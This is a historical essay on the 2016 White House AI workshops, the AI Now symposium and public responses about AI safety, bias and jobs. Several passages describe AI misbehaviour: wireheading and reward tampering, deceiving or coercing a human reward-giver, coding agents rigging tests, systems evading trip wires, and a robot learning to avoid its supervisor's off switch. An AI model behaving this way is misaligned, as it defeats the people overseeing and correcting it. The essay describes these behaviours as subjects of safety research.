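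The most worrying cause for advanced AI is that a reward must physically exist somewhere, such as in a sensor or a chip. A system with enough freedom to act could interfere with that hardware and give itself the maximum reward. If a person gives the reward, the system would gain by deceiving or coercing that person. AI risk researchers called this "wireheading" and had been writing about it for years.

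None of the paper's remedies is a complete answer. A cap on total reward does little to get the office cleaned, because with a cap of 150 points the robot with the covered camera reaches the cap first, after 15 minutes. Designers can combine several measures, which are harder to fool together unless they share a weakness. They can also plant a loophole as a trip wire and stop the system if it exploits it, though the paper acknowledged that a capable enough system might recognise the trap and avoid it.

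Ten years later, researchers have not solved any of the five problems, and reward hacking still turns up in commercial products. Coding agents, for example, sometimes rig the tests meant to check their programs instead of fixing the programs. Oversight has also become harder, and leading developers now plan to have AI systems help people check other AI systems' work.

### Superintelligence, "the elephant in the room"

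Horvitz raised the subject first. According to the attendee, he called superintelligence the "elephant in the room" and said it was the reason some people had come, which amused parts of the audience. He told his colleagues that they would have to engage with the worries of both the public and the experts who shared them. He did not say whether he thought the worries were reasonable. Microsoft's record of his talk, *Reflections on Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), confirms the date and the event.

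Mallah spoke later that day on "medium-term" AI safety. He argued that a small error in specifying what people value, even in one factor, could lead to a very bad outcome. The reasoning resembles the case of the vase. If a city lets a system run its traffic and scores it on journey times and fuel but not noise, the system will allow a great deal of noise to save a few seconds. Mallah also said that a system exploring an open-ended world would eventually discover facts about itself, including how its own reward works, and that this could lead to reward hacking or a loss of control. He wanted engineers to extend verification to systems that modify themselves.

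The audience listened politely, and nobody asked Mallah a question in the panel that followed. The attendee suspected that some people had dismissed him as one of the superintelligence crowd. But the next speaker, Tom Mitchell, a senior computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, credited Mallah with the point that engineers cannot fully test a learning system before its release.

Amodei presented the technical problems without the science fiction. By the attendee's account, he thought the public paid too much attention to general AI and superintelligence, and he described long-term concerns as "extreme versions of accident risk". He considered it too early to work on them directly and thought people who cared about them would do best to start with the safety of current systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a recorded talk by Amodei, has the same emphasis on near-term problems that researchers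 can test. It is probably a recording of this talk, since he mentions an introduction by "Bill". He held a similar view a year later, when he told jefftk (2017, *Conversation with Dario Amodei*) that the most valuable safety research also helps with today's problems.

The paper had ties to the AI risk researchers. Amodei and colleagues thanked people from that community for comments, and a grant from the Future of Life Institute supported one of them, Paul Christiano. The attendee thought the paper resembled much of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work in different language, and that mainstream AI researchers had received it far better. Amodei and colleagues, however, described the institute's work as more philosophical and their own as experimental, and they warned that extreme scenarios could make a discussion speculative and imprecise.

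Whether Amodei's strategy is enough depends on how well lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. A designer who sees a cleaning robot cover its camera can rewrite the reward, but this approach works only while failures are visible and do little harm. Bostrom's argument was about a system that could hide its failures or prevent the repair, and the paper's caveat about trip wires concerns the same problem. But nobody in 2016 had such a system to experiment on, and Amodei's proposal at least gave an agency something it could fund.

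Most people at the workshop did not take up that disagreement. Claire Le Goues of Carnegie Mellon wanted to deal with the problems "we already have" before discussing Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. According to the attendee, Felten thought neither a robot apocalypse nor mass unemployment was likely. He co-chaired the group that gave the official verdict on superintelligence in October. A government contractor was glad that officials were not worried about it. The attendee was surprised that almost nobody took long-term safety seriously, and thought that none of them knew the actual research. The second judgement is weak because it rests partly on about a dozen conversations with people from outside the AI risk organisations, and the attendee later admitted not having asked any of them directly.

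*Transcript* (Conn, 2016) gives some independent support for the first impression. Conn, who worked for the Future of Life Institute and watched all four of the originally planned workshops, also noticed how often researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Conn found this odd because the same researchers then described problems of control, transparency and bias that would matter for advanced AI too. Both observers belonged to or sympathised with the side that felt ignored, so they may have been quick to notice a slight.

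### The fear of a public backlash

Moore, who said he spoke for the consensus of his university's computer scientists, warned the Monday workshop of a different catastrophe. He said AI could soon save many lives, but an accident might frighten the public into stopping the research. People would notice one death in a driverless car and overlook the hundreds of people the technology had saved. He gave a period of 12 to 24 months for these issues and called on researchers to avoid causing another "AI winter", a collapse in funding for the field.

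He acknowledged that safe design would involve hard choices. For example, a car might have to be programmed either to hit a deer or to avoid it when hitting it would very slightly improve the passenger's chance of survival. Someone would have to specify in the software how many deer a human life is worth, much as civil engineers assume a figure for how much to spend to save a life. His surviving slides on ethical dilemmas, which show odds of one in a million and one in ten million, fit this account.

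Grotto made the political version of the argument on the Tuesday. He compared AI with genetically modified crops in Europe in the 1990s. He said the crops promised large economic and health benefits, but the public focused on a few health incidents and lost trust in governments and producers, and the crops were never widely used there. He concluded that a government should never assume people will see the benefits of a new technology for themselves. In the discussion afterwards, someone pointed out that farmers had also feared for their livelihoods. That detail makes the comparison more awkward for AI, because workers who expect to lose their jobs to a machine are not misinformed about its risks.

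Fear of a backlash gave officials and companies a selfish reason to fund safety research, but also a reason to keep superintelligence off the agenda, because talk of human extinction could cause the panic they wanted to avoid. Moore asked to keep unintended failures separate from "superintelligence type scenarios". The attendee replied in the notes that this strategy made perfect sense only if the long-term worries were completely unfounded, because otherwise public alarm would be partly justified. The attendee advised AI risk researchers to reassure their colleagues by opposing uninformed scare stories and making clear that they did not want to cut funding for AI research.

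On 30 June, two days after the workshop, Tesla disclosed that a driver had died in May while using its Autopilot system. Uber's fatal crash came within the 24 months in Moore's prediction. Uber halted its road tests for most of 2018 and Arizona withdrew the company's permission to test there, but AI research did not freeze and investment in it kept growing. Moore was right that a serious accident was coming, but he overestimated how far the public reaction would spread beyond the company responsible. The AI subcommittee quoted him in the October 2016 report, along with the paper by Amodei and colleagues.

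### Fairness at a safety workshop

Fairness had no panel of its own in Pittsburgh. It came up on the Monday, when someone asked Moore about AI taking its ethics from the mostly white people of the United States and Britain, where developers were building most of it. According to the attendee, Moore had no direct answer and said that society, regulators, manufacturers and human rights organisations would have to decide such matters together. But the question was about who gets to take part, and his list left open how people outside those two countries would be included.

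On the Tuesday, the panel on mathematical models included Anupam Datta of Carnegie Mellon, whose recent research was about discrimination. In 2015 he and two colleagues had created simulated web users who differed only in the sex given in their Google advertising settings. Google showed an advertisement for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000 to the male group 1,852 times and to the female group 318 times. In May 2016 Datta and two other colleagues published a way to measure how much any one input, such as age or sex, affects an algorithm's decisions. The method replaces that input with random values, leaves the other inputs unchanged and counts how often the outcome changes. The attendee's notes, which are about the control problem, do not mention Datta's talk.

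Amodei treated the two subjects as compatible. He said on the August podcast that one of the incidents that had drawn him to safety was Google's photo software labelling black people as gorillas. He blamed both the classifier and its training data, and said the software had no means of detecting that the label was offensive. An AI ethics researcher would have called the incident discrimination, and in Amodei's terms it was also an accident. His paper nevertheless listed fairness among "related problems", with privacy and security, and left it to others.

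Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later questioned that boundary in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which matched three of the five problems with real cases. They found that the original paper's vocabulary described part of what went wrong but left out much about the people and institutions around each system. The original paper defines an accident by the designer's intentions. By that definition, if a lender or court is content with a biased system, no accident has occurred, however badly the system treats the people it assesses.

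## The AI Now symposium in New York, 7 July 2016

Nine days after the Pittsburgh workshop, OSTP held its fifth and last public event at New York University. The symposium covered the social and economic effects of AI, and OSTP's partners were the National Economic Council and the university's Information Law Institute. The co-chairs were Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker, who had founded Google's Open Research group. Crawford was also a senior research fellow at the institute, which probably helps explain why the university hosted the event.

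As its name suggests, the AI Now symposium focused on the near term. NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016) says it covered the next five to ten years and had four themes, which were social inequality, labour, health and ethics. Crawford called these "the structural issues of the present" and said they came down to who would benefit from AI systems, who would decide how they worked and who would face the risks. The time limit excluded superintelligence from the programme without anyone having to argue that it was impossible.

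According to the AI Now Institute, which grew out of the event, about 100 experts attended a closed workshop during the day and a free public programme in the evening. The organisers sent the experts a primer on each theme beforehand and later published videos from both parts of the day, so the workshop was much less closed than the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico. They invited Michael Zimmer, an information policy scholar whose research centre, CIPR, wrote that the event aimed to build "new bridges across different communities", listing industry, academia and civil society. The two main press reports of the evening name no speaker from an AI risk institute. The closest was Mustafa Suleyman, who spoke about hospitals and was from DeepMind, whose founders had been guests at the Puerto Rico conference.

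### Furman's worry about too little AI

Jason Furman, chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, was probably addressing the invited experts, since he twice referred to "this morning" in his speech. Furman (2016), in *Is This Time Different?*, said his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of AI". Productivity, or output per hour, had grown by about 2% a year in advanced economies between 1994 and 2004, but by only 1% a year in the following decade, a slowdown that stretches the time it takes to double from 35 years to 70. Industrial robots had raised productivity a little, and AI was still too new to show up in the figures. Furman wanted the government to pay for more basic research, which companies neglect because their competitors share the benefits. He put private investment in AI at $2.4 billion in 2015, compared with about $200 million from the National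 Science Foundation.

Furman was less optimistic about wages. He accepted economists' usual answer to fears of mass unemployment, that new jobs have always replaced old ones, but worried that people would keep their jobs only by accepting lower pay. In 1975 full-time workers with only a high school education earned over 80% as much as college graduates, and by 2014 they earned less than 60%. The share of men aged 25 to 54 who had a job or were looking for one had also fallen, from 98% in the 1950s to 88%. The economy might adjust in the long run, but he thought the "short run" could last for decades.

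His most striking figures were about which workers automation would affect:

| Hourly wage | Furman's figure for automation risk |
|---|---|
| Less than $20 | 83% |
| $20 to $40 | 31% |
| More than $40 | 4% |

In the speech, Furman called these the percentages of jobs that would come under pressure, but his chart labels them as median probabilities. If three low-paid occupations have a 60%, 83% and 95% chance of automation, the median is 83%, but that doesn't mean 83% of the jobs will go. The probabilities came from a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford. They had experts judge whether machines could do each of 70 occupations, then used a machine learning program to extend those judgements to about 700.

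Furman called their estimates "highly uncertain". Frey and Osborne put about half of US jobs at risk, while researchers at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had already published a figure of 9%. The OECD researchers looked at the tasks that individual workers reported doing, and many people in occupations classed as high-risk spend part of the day on work that is hard to automate. Furman argued that low-paid jobs would still be more at risk than high-paid ones even if the exact numbers were wrong. But in 2023 researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania estimated that language models would generally affect better-paid occupations more, because so much of that work consists of reading and writing.

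Some technologists proposed responding to automation with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. Furman opposed using it to replace existing benefits, which go mostly to people on low incomes. Spreading the same money across all households would leave the poorest with less. He also thought the policy gave up too early on keeping people in work, and he preferred training, help with finding jobs, more progressive taxes and stronger collective bargaining. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whom Quartz interviewed for its coverage of the speech, also worried about distribution, warning that AI could increase total wealth and still leave many people poorer.

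Furman, the president's chief economist, told AI ethics researchers at the event most sympathetic to them that the country's first reaction to nearly any innovation should be to cheer. He discussed bias in one paragraph of his fourteen-page text. There he supported the use of prediction software in decisions about whom to release before trial, but warned that people with their own biases write the algorithms and collect the data.

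### Biased advertisements and hospital data

The evening speakers spoke more about harm. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard told a story she called "The Day My Computer Was Racist", which is recounted in Inverse's *A.I. Policy Is Lagging Way Behind in America*. A reporter searched for Sweeney's name on Google and found an ad offering to look up her arrest record, although she had never been arrested. Sweeney then ran a study and found that such ads appeared significantly more often with names common among black people.

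Sweeney said that the system learned from clicks. For example, an advertiser might supply two texts for every name, one that mentions arrests and one that offers contact details. Google's software shows each text 500 times to people searching for typically black names. If the arrest text gets 15 clicks and the neutral text gets 10, the software starts to show the arrest text more often. For typically white names, the neutral text gets more clicks, so the software shows that one more often. Nobody has given the software any information about race, but its choices reflect the prejudice of the people who clicked. Sweeney said that Google could have corrected this and "chose not to". When her study came out in 2013, Google had replied that it did no racial profiling and that advertisers chose their own keywords.

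Sweeney wanted elected officials to control the norms that AI systems follow. GeekWire reports that she called for algorithms that outsiders could inspect and test, perhaps through something like *Consumer Reports* product reviews. Nicole Wong, Felten's predecessor at the White House, spoke of a "growing asymmetry in power" between those who use big data and the people it affects. Roy Austin, of the White House Domestic Policy Council, thought AI could improve policing or lead to serious abuses of privacy, depending on who could see the data and for how long.

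Other speakers asked whether AI was the right tool at all. Lucy Suchman, who studies how people work with machines, doubted that a robot could look after old people and suggested paying human carers more. The economist Henry Siu said the routine jobs already lost to automation were not coming back. David Edelman, a technology adviser to the president, expected further job losses to be gradual. Both recommended education throughout working life.

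Suleyman said DeepMind was training software on a million eye scans from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. He said an independent panel reviewed the company's work in Britain, where privacy law was stricter than in America. Sweeney remarked that Suleyman could have started much faster in the United States, where "you just get the data". In 2018 DeepMind and Moorfields reported that the software recommended referrals about as accurately as leading specialists. Suleyman's assurance about privacy looks weaker, because in 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that another London hospital trust, the Royal Free, had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients for a separate project.

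### Chairs from Google and Microsoft

Both co-chairs openly worked for companies that made and sold the technology under discussion, and NYU Law identified each by her employer. Microsoft's *Recap* (2016) went further and said Crawford had been there to "represent Microsoft". That is an awkward description of someone leading a public inquiry into who benefits from AI, though it comes from a corporate blog, and Crawford may well not have gone that far herself.

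Sweeney accused Google of tolerating a racist outcome, even though a Google employee co-chaired the event, so the programme does not look like a company's attempt to protect itself. Company influence could still have quietly shaped the choice of remedies to discuss, and published accounts of the day can't rule that out.

Whittaker's later career is some evidence of how far Google's tolerance went. She helped to organise a mass walkout of Google staff in November 2018. The following April she told colleagues that the company had said she would have to give up her work on AI ethics to stay. Google denied retaliating against her, and she left in July 2019. Her 2021 essay *The Steep Cost of Capture* warns that AI is "concentrating industrial power". It argues that academic researchers have come to depend on a few large companies like Google, her employer when she co-chaired the symposium, for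 data and computing power, and that this dependence affects which questions they feel able to ask.

### The AI Now report and its two kinds of bias

Crawford, Whittaker and four co-authors published *The AI Now Report* on 22 September 2016. One of the four was Solon Barocas, who had co-organised the first workshop on fairness in machine learning in 2014. According to Crawford's publication list, the report was 25 pages long and the group submitted it to OSTP. Few other outsiders had such a route to the officials, but the report came out two months after the deadline for public comments and less than three weeks before the October report, so it may have been too late to change much.

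The authors distinguished two ways in which data can be biased. In one, the data are a poor record of the world. For example, Boston's Street Bump app used the motion sensors in residents' phones to detect potholes as they drove, but older and poorer people were less likely to own smartphones, so their streets produced fewer reports. Better collection can fix this, and Boston first gave the app to its own road inspectors, who drove all over the city.

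In the other, the data accurately describe an unfair world. Suppose a company has promoted men ahead of equally able women for thirty years. A program that learns from its personnel files to predict who will succeed will favour men. Every entry in the files may be correct, so cleaning the data will not help. Someone has to decide that the program shouldn't repeat the company's preference for men, and what it should do instead. These are political choices, and the people they disadvantage are likely to object.

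A single set of records can have both faults. The arrest data used to test COMPAS reflect where police patrol as well as real differences in how people live, and the data alone don't show how much each contributes to a gap.

### Eight recommendations

| Subject | What the report recommended |
|---|---|
| Access to AI development | Share data, computing power, education and training more widely, especially with groups that lack them |
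| Work | Update fair labour standards for workplaces where software manages people, and study other ways of distributing income |
| Notice and redress | Support research on measuring accuracy and fairness, and on telling people about automated decisions and letting them contest errors |
| Legal protection for auditors | Make clear that two federal computer laws do not restrict research into the fairness of AI systems |
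| Social impact | Fund ways of measuring what AI systems do in real life, and help agencies use them in enforcement |
| Affected communities | Design systems together with the people they will affect |
| Diversity | Bring more kinds of people and more academic disciplines into AI development |
| Professional ethics | Update codes of ethics, and teach civil rights and ethics to computer science students |

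The recommendation on work went further than Furman, since it left open the changes to income distribution that he had argued against. The rest of the list was fairly mild. Much of it was for research or collaboration, and none of it would have required companies to get permission before releasing a product.

People need notice of a decision before they can seek redress. A person who doesn't know that software rejected her rental application will assume the landlord found someone better and never ask whether the software confused her with somebody else. US credit law already required both notice and redress for credit reports. The authors wanted research into doing the same for automated decisions more generally, and into what it would mean to opt out of them, but they did not propose a legal right. The European Union had adopted one that April, in a data protection law that took effect in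 2018 and lets people contest some fully automated decisions.

The legal protection addressed a problem researchers already had. Auditors often use false profiles to test a website for discrimination, as Anupam Datta and his colleagues had done with Google's job advertisements. Many sites forbid false profiles and automated data collection in their terms of service. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to exceed authorised access to a computer, and some prosecutors had taken this to include breaking a site's terms. An auditor could therefore be prosecuted for breaking a rule that the audited company had written.

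Eight days before the symposium, four academics and a media company, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union, had sued the government over the same law. A federal judge ruled in 2020 that breaking a website's terms was not by itself a crime under the act, and the Supreme Court narrowed the law further in 2021. The other law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, bans people from bypassing digital locks on copyrighted material, including software. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt researchers who test generative AI for bias. The changes sought in the report have therefore largely happened under the first law, but less so under the second. A company can still close an auditor's account or sue for breach of contract.

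The authors argued that the people who live with a system are often better placed than its developers to describe what it does. Residents of a heavily policed neighbourhood may know, for example, that a cluster of arrests followed a change in patrols and not a rise in crime, which a developer could not tell from a spreadsheet. It is harder to decide who speaks for a community, and what happens if the community doesn't want the city to buy the system. Co-design gives residents a say in how a system works, but the authors did not say whether residents could refuse it.

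### "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem"

In the part on ethics, Crawford, Whittaker and their colleagues wrote that debate had tended to focus on a hypothetical general AI rather than systems already in use. They cited Crawford's essay "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", which *The New York Times* had published on 25 June, two days before the Pittsburgh workshop began. Crawford summarised the essay on Twitter as "why billionaires fear the rise of an AI apex predator", and the University of Pennsylvania account pennmkse reposted her summary.

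Crawford began with the warnings of Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom, which she said had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called the warnings a distraction from discrimination that was already happening. Her examples included camera software that mistakenly labelled Asian people as blinking, and police software that learns from past arrests. If the police software sends more officers to a neighbourhood because of its record, they will make more arrests there, and the new arrests will seem to confirm the prediction. Crawford ended by arguing that the loudest warnings about superintelligence came from rich white men, who might see a machine predator as the greatest threat because they faced few others.

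Crawford made two separate claims. The first was that people worry most about dangers that could reach them, so a field with few women or black researchers will overlook some harms. This is plausible, but it doesn't bear on whether Bostrom was right that superintelligence is dangerous. The second was that attention to superintelligence detracts from work on present harms. Her examples showed that the harms were real, but she gave no evidence that anyone had neglected them because of Bostrom. Crawford and Calo (2016) made the same charge that October in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in *Nature*.

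### Does one fear crowd out the other?

Nobody tested the distraction claim in 2016. It became much more prominent in 2023, after leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Researchers then began to look for evidence.

The most direct test of the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms was on individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. If the claim is right, people who have just read about extinction should worry less about bias and lost jobs.

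The extinction stories mostly did not distract readers from present harms. They raised people's estimates of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and in the first experiment they also slightly raised concern about present harms. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

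The experiments measured what people said just after reading a few headlines. But Crawford was writing about money and conferences, and a foundation or ministry can move its budget elsewhere even while the public stays worried about biased software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes this point about the study. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms.

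News coverage gives another partial answer. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language news articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They sorted the effects into six categories, and existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. Existential risk therefore did not dominate the news, even when the people warning about it were most visible. The ranking doesn't show how much coverage the other subjects would have received if existential risk had not been in the news.

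Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. Neither subject had displaced the other at these conferences, though two of the twelve specialise in ethics, and "safety" here includes much ordinary engineering as well as fears about superintelligence.

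Roytburg and Miller focused on who worked with whom and found that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. They reported that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields. The figure was still 53% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of it comes from how co-authorship works in general, not from a particularly fragile link between the fields. Their finding that the two groups seldom work together is well supported, but this separation is a different problem from one group taking the other's resources.

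Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, divided the argument into two steps. Talk of extinction must cause something, such as more investment in AI, more influence for technology executives or laws about future systems, and that effect must draw attention away from present harms. They found little evidence for either step. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and executives have dominated policy debates in many industries where nobody mentioned extinction. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the argument predicts. They accepted that there are some trade-offs, since a regulator who cares most about one kind of risk may choose measures that do little for another.

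AI ethics and AI risk are most likely to compete when someone has to divide a fixed amount of time or space, such as an evening with a few panels. The New York organisers devoted theirs to present harms. OSTP avoided much of the conflict by giving safety and social effects separate days. It is harder to judge whether the two fields competed for money. The best-known sum behind AI risk research at the time was the $10 million Musk gave the Future of Life Institute in 2015. He gave it because he was afraid of superintelligence, and it is hard to believe he would otherwise have spent it on auditing sentencing software. Competition is more likely over government research budgets, because the same agencies could fund either kind of work, but none of these studies measured those budgets.

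## The 161 written responses, June to September 2016

On 27 June, OSTP published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, opening the process to people who had not attended a workshop. OSTP accepted responses until 22 July and would not consider any over 2,000 words. The notice listed eleven topics. The first four matched the workshops planned in May and included "the safety and control issues for AI" and "the social and economic implications of AI". Most of the others were about research gaps, training, data sets and prizes.

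AI risk researchers therefore had a topic that matched their concern almost exactly. AI ethics researchers had to divide their concerns between the topics of law and social effects, because the notice did not mention fairness, discrimination or ethics. It mentioned criminal justice and social welfare, but as areas where AI could improve government services.

Felten and Lyons (2016) released all 161 responses on 6 September, as a document and in a machine-readable format. The responses in the document, OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), vary in quality. One person signed as Master Yoda of the Jedi Order. At least two comments appear twice, and several people wrote more than once, so 161 is the number of submissions, not people.

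The responses seem to be in order of arrival. Number 35 is dated 4 July, and number 74 came from someone who had heard of the request only on 20 July, so more than half probably came in the last three days. Among the first 90, at least 20 mentioned AI that exceeds human intelligence or escapes human control, and five named bias in algorithms or their data as a problem. These counts include people who raised a subject only to dismiss it. Three responses mentioned both subjects, and all three played down the fear of a takeover. The figures are a poor guide to the whole file, because most of the institutes, companies and associations discussed below wrote later. They may be a better guide to what the public had heard about AI, since four of the 90 mentioned the *Terminator* films.

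### Research funding for long-term safety

Nick Bostrom's response for the Future of Humanity Institute listed four research topics as "shovel ready", a term for projects that can start as soon as they are funded: scalable oversight, reward hacking, interruptibility and value learning. The first two were also in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Bostrom wanted systems to behave as if people were watching closely even when feedback was rare, and not to cause problems in order to earn rewards for solving them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reprinted the list with other comments on long-term safety in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*.

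Interruptibility means that people can stop a system without teaching it to avoid being stopped. Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The short one allows 10 deliveries a day, but on half of the days a supervisor on that route switches the robot off before it starts work, so it averages 5. The long one allows 8 and avoids the supervisor. A robot trained to make as many deliveries as possible will learn to take the long route, and so to avoid its supervisor, even though nobody intended that.

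Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute had shown in 2016 that some training methods prevent this. The robot learns as though the interruptions would never happen, so it keeps valuing the short route at 10 deliveries and the supervisor can still stop it. But the robot has no reason to keep the off switch working, and might break it by accident.

In value learning, a system observes what people do and infers what they want. This is difficult because people make mistakes. If the system assumes that people always achieve what they intend, it will infer that someone who loses at chess wanted to lose. It has to account for how people go wrong as well as what they want, and behaviour alone may not separate the two, since a father who loses to his daughter on purpose can make the same moves as a bad player.

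Andrew Critch of MIRI thought that work on near-term problems would help but would leave some dangers undiscovered. He gave the example of AI systems that coordinate with or threaten each other without communicating. Ordinary game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, assumes that players cannot read each other's minds, but one program can read another's code. Suppose two programs must each choose to cooperate or cheat, and each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. A theorem in logic implies that both will find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Critch had recently extended this result to programs with limited computing time.

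Critch also wanted AI researchers to learn from computer security, where people spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. In his response, which OSTP published, he gave two warnings about politics. If campaigners frightened the public before experts had time to think, the experts might become defensive and dismiss the problem. If companies or countries raced to build general AI, they would have less time to make it safe. Critch did not know how to get them to cooperate, but he was sure that time pressure would make the control problem harder to solve.

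Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, sent a separate response. He explained that researchers were worried about machines that pursue their programmed goals "all too well" when those goals differ from what people intended, not about machines becoming conscious and rebelling. He asked for technical research and for incentives for developers to work together, perhaps across national borders. But he advised against "broad regulatory interventions", because experts disagreed about AI's future and the technology could save many lives in the meantime.

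Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued that profits from AI pay for more AI research, but that companies have less reason to pay for work on safety, ethics and policy. He therefore wanted the government to fund a long list of topics, including MIRI's research agenda and the problems that Amodei and colleagues had described. His colleague Richard Mallah, who had spoken in Pittsburgh, sent a response with some of the same wording. Mallah also opposed giving AI systems legal rights, arguing that the people behind a system could use those rights for their own ends.

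OpenAI, then a seven-month-old non-profit laboratory, wrote one paragraph about long-term safety in its response. Ian Goodfellow wrote the response with colleagues and Jack Clark, a Bloomberg reporter who later co-founded Anthropic. They asked for public money to study how AI systems could learn what their users want, so that researchers could start work before serious problems arose. They wrote much more about security. A change to a photograph of a stop sign, too slight for a person to notice, could make a machine learning system read it as a yield sign. The same altered image often fools other systems, so an attacker can develop it on a home-made model without access to the target. OpenAI wanted the government to test its own systems, including the military's self-driving vehicles, for this weakness.

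OpenAI was far more pessimistic about jobs than Jason Furman had been in New York. It predicted that AI would eventually make most people "permanently unemployable", and recommended that the government plan for sudden unemployment as it does for natural disasters. It also argued for easier immigration for AI researchers, partly because countries that overtook the United States in AI could "out-smart us". This is an argument for racing, which Critch had asked governments and companies to avoid.

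The AI risk researchers had varied allies among the other respondents. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, estimated that about 100 people were working fully on AI safety, compared with about 10,000 trying to make machines more capable. He most feared people who would build a dangerous AI on purpose, such as criminals, armies and doomsday cults. He wanted researchers to study how they might do it, much as security specialists publish the attacks they discover.

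Gordon Irlam, writing for a charitable foundation, was unusual in asking the government to consider withholding research money. IARPA, the intelligence research agency, was spending $100 million on MICrONS, a project to map the wiring in a cubic millimetre of brain tissue. Irlam thought this kind of work could lead to human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, and wanted the government to fund it only if the benefits clearly outweighed the risk. His argument was weakest in assuming that a wiring diagram would lead to an understanding of the brain. The MICrONS team published its map in 2025. By then, ordinary machine learning was well ahead as a route to capable AI.

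### Bias, ethics and the right to a correction

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Santa Clara University, called the request's failure to mention ethics "a significant blind spot" and thought a vague reference to the public good was no substitute. She worried about hidden biases in policing, lending, education, housing, health care and employment. In her view, the "highly speculative fears" of Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates too often drew attention away from such problems.

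Vallor also warned about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement too much. This weakens the common safeguard of human review, because a judge who is supposed to check a risk score may just accept it. She asked for research grants in AI ethics, studies of how ethicists and engineers could work together, and ethics training for regulators and policymakers.

Terry Bollinger, who wrote as a private individual, described how bias could spread through software that recognises people and events. Before any reasoning, the software applies a label that carries an estimate of how dangerous or trustworthy someone is. Later reasoning starts from that estimate and can't fully undo it. If the people who train the system share a racial bias, the system could repeat it worldwide, for instance whenever it assesses a traffic accident. Bollinger considered such amplified human error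 the deepest safety risk from current AI, and thought existing systems were far from able to plot a takeover.

Gisela Wilson of the University of Wisconsin drew on Kate Crawford, danah boyd and ProPublica to propose an "ethical filter", a second program that would look for signs of bias in cases where a company's software had rejected someone. Independent researchers would build the filter and companies would run it themselves, so they could not use the secrecy of their code as an excuse to avoid the check. The idea is attractive, but the filter would need a definition of fairness, and the dispute over COMPAS would soon show that two reasonable definitions can conflict.

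Tuna Oezer of the company System AI wanted people to have a right to demand corrections when software misclassified them, and gave the example of someone put on a no-fly list by mistake. Ryan Calo had used the same example before the Seattle workshop. Two months after Oezer's response, *The AI Now Report* called for research on redress but not for a legal right. Kim Rees of the design company Periscopic was more hopeful and wanted AI to help people overcome their biases. She suggested a public version of the Pentagon's research agency, whose projects might include fairness in policing and software to help overworked public defenders.

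Google's response, one of those that MIRI excerpted, recommended "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the work of Moritz Hardt and others on bias and discrimination. Hardt, who had co-organised the 2014 Montreal workshop on fairness, now worked at Google, so the company was partly praising its own staff. Google wanted engineering research to solve both safety and bias problems. Better engineering might have reduced the errors that worried Oezer, but it would not have given anyone a right to challenge them.

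### The sceptics

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society and a co-host of the Washington workshop, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. It blamed Bostrom's book and famous people from outside the field for spreading the idea. But it also wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. It warned that systems were starting to make decisions too fast and on too large a scale for people to monitor, as in high-speed financial trading. It also said that nobody yet knew how to build ethical principles into machines. Its practical requests were fairly close to Bostrom's, though it rejected his main reason for them.

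The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, argued that fears of rogue AI assume that machines can become sentient, and that machines actually operate within limits that people set. This answered the version of the argument found in films, but Soares had specifically denied that his concern depended on consciousness. A cleaning robot could cover its camera to collect a higher score without being conscious.

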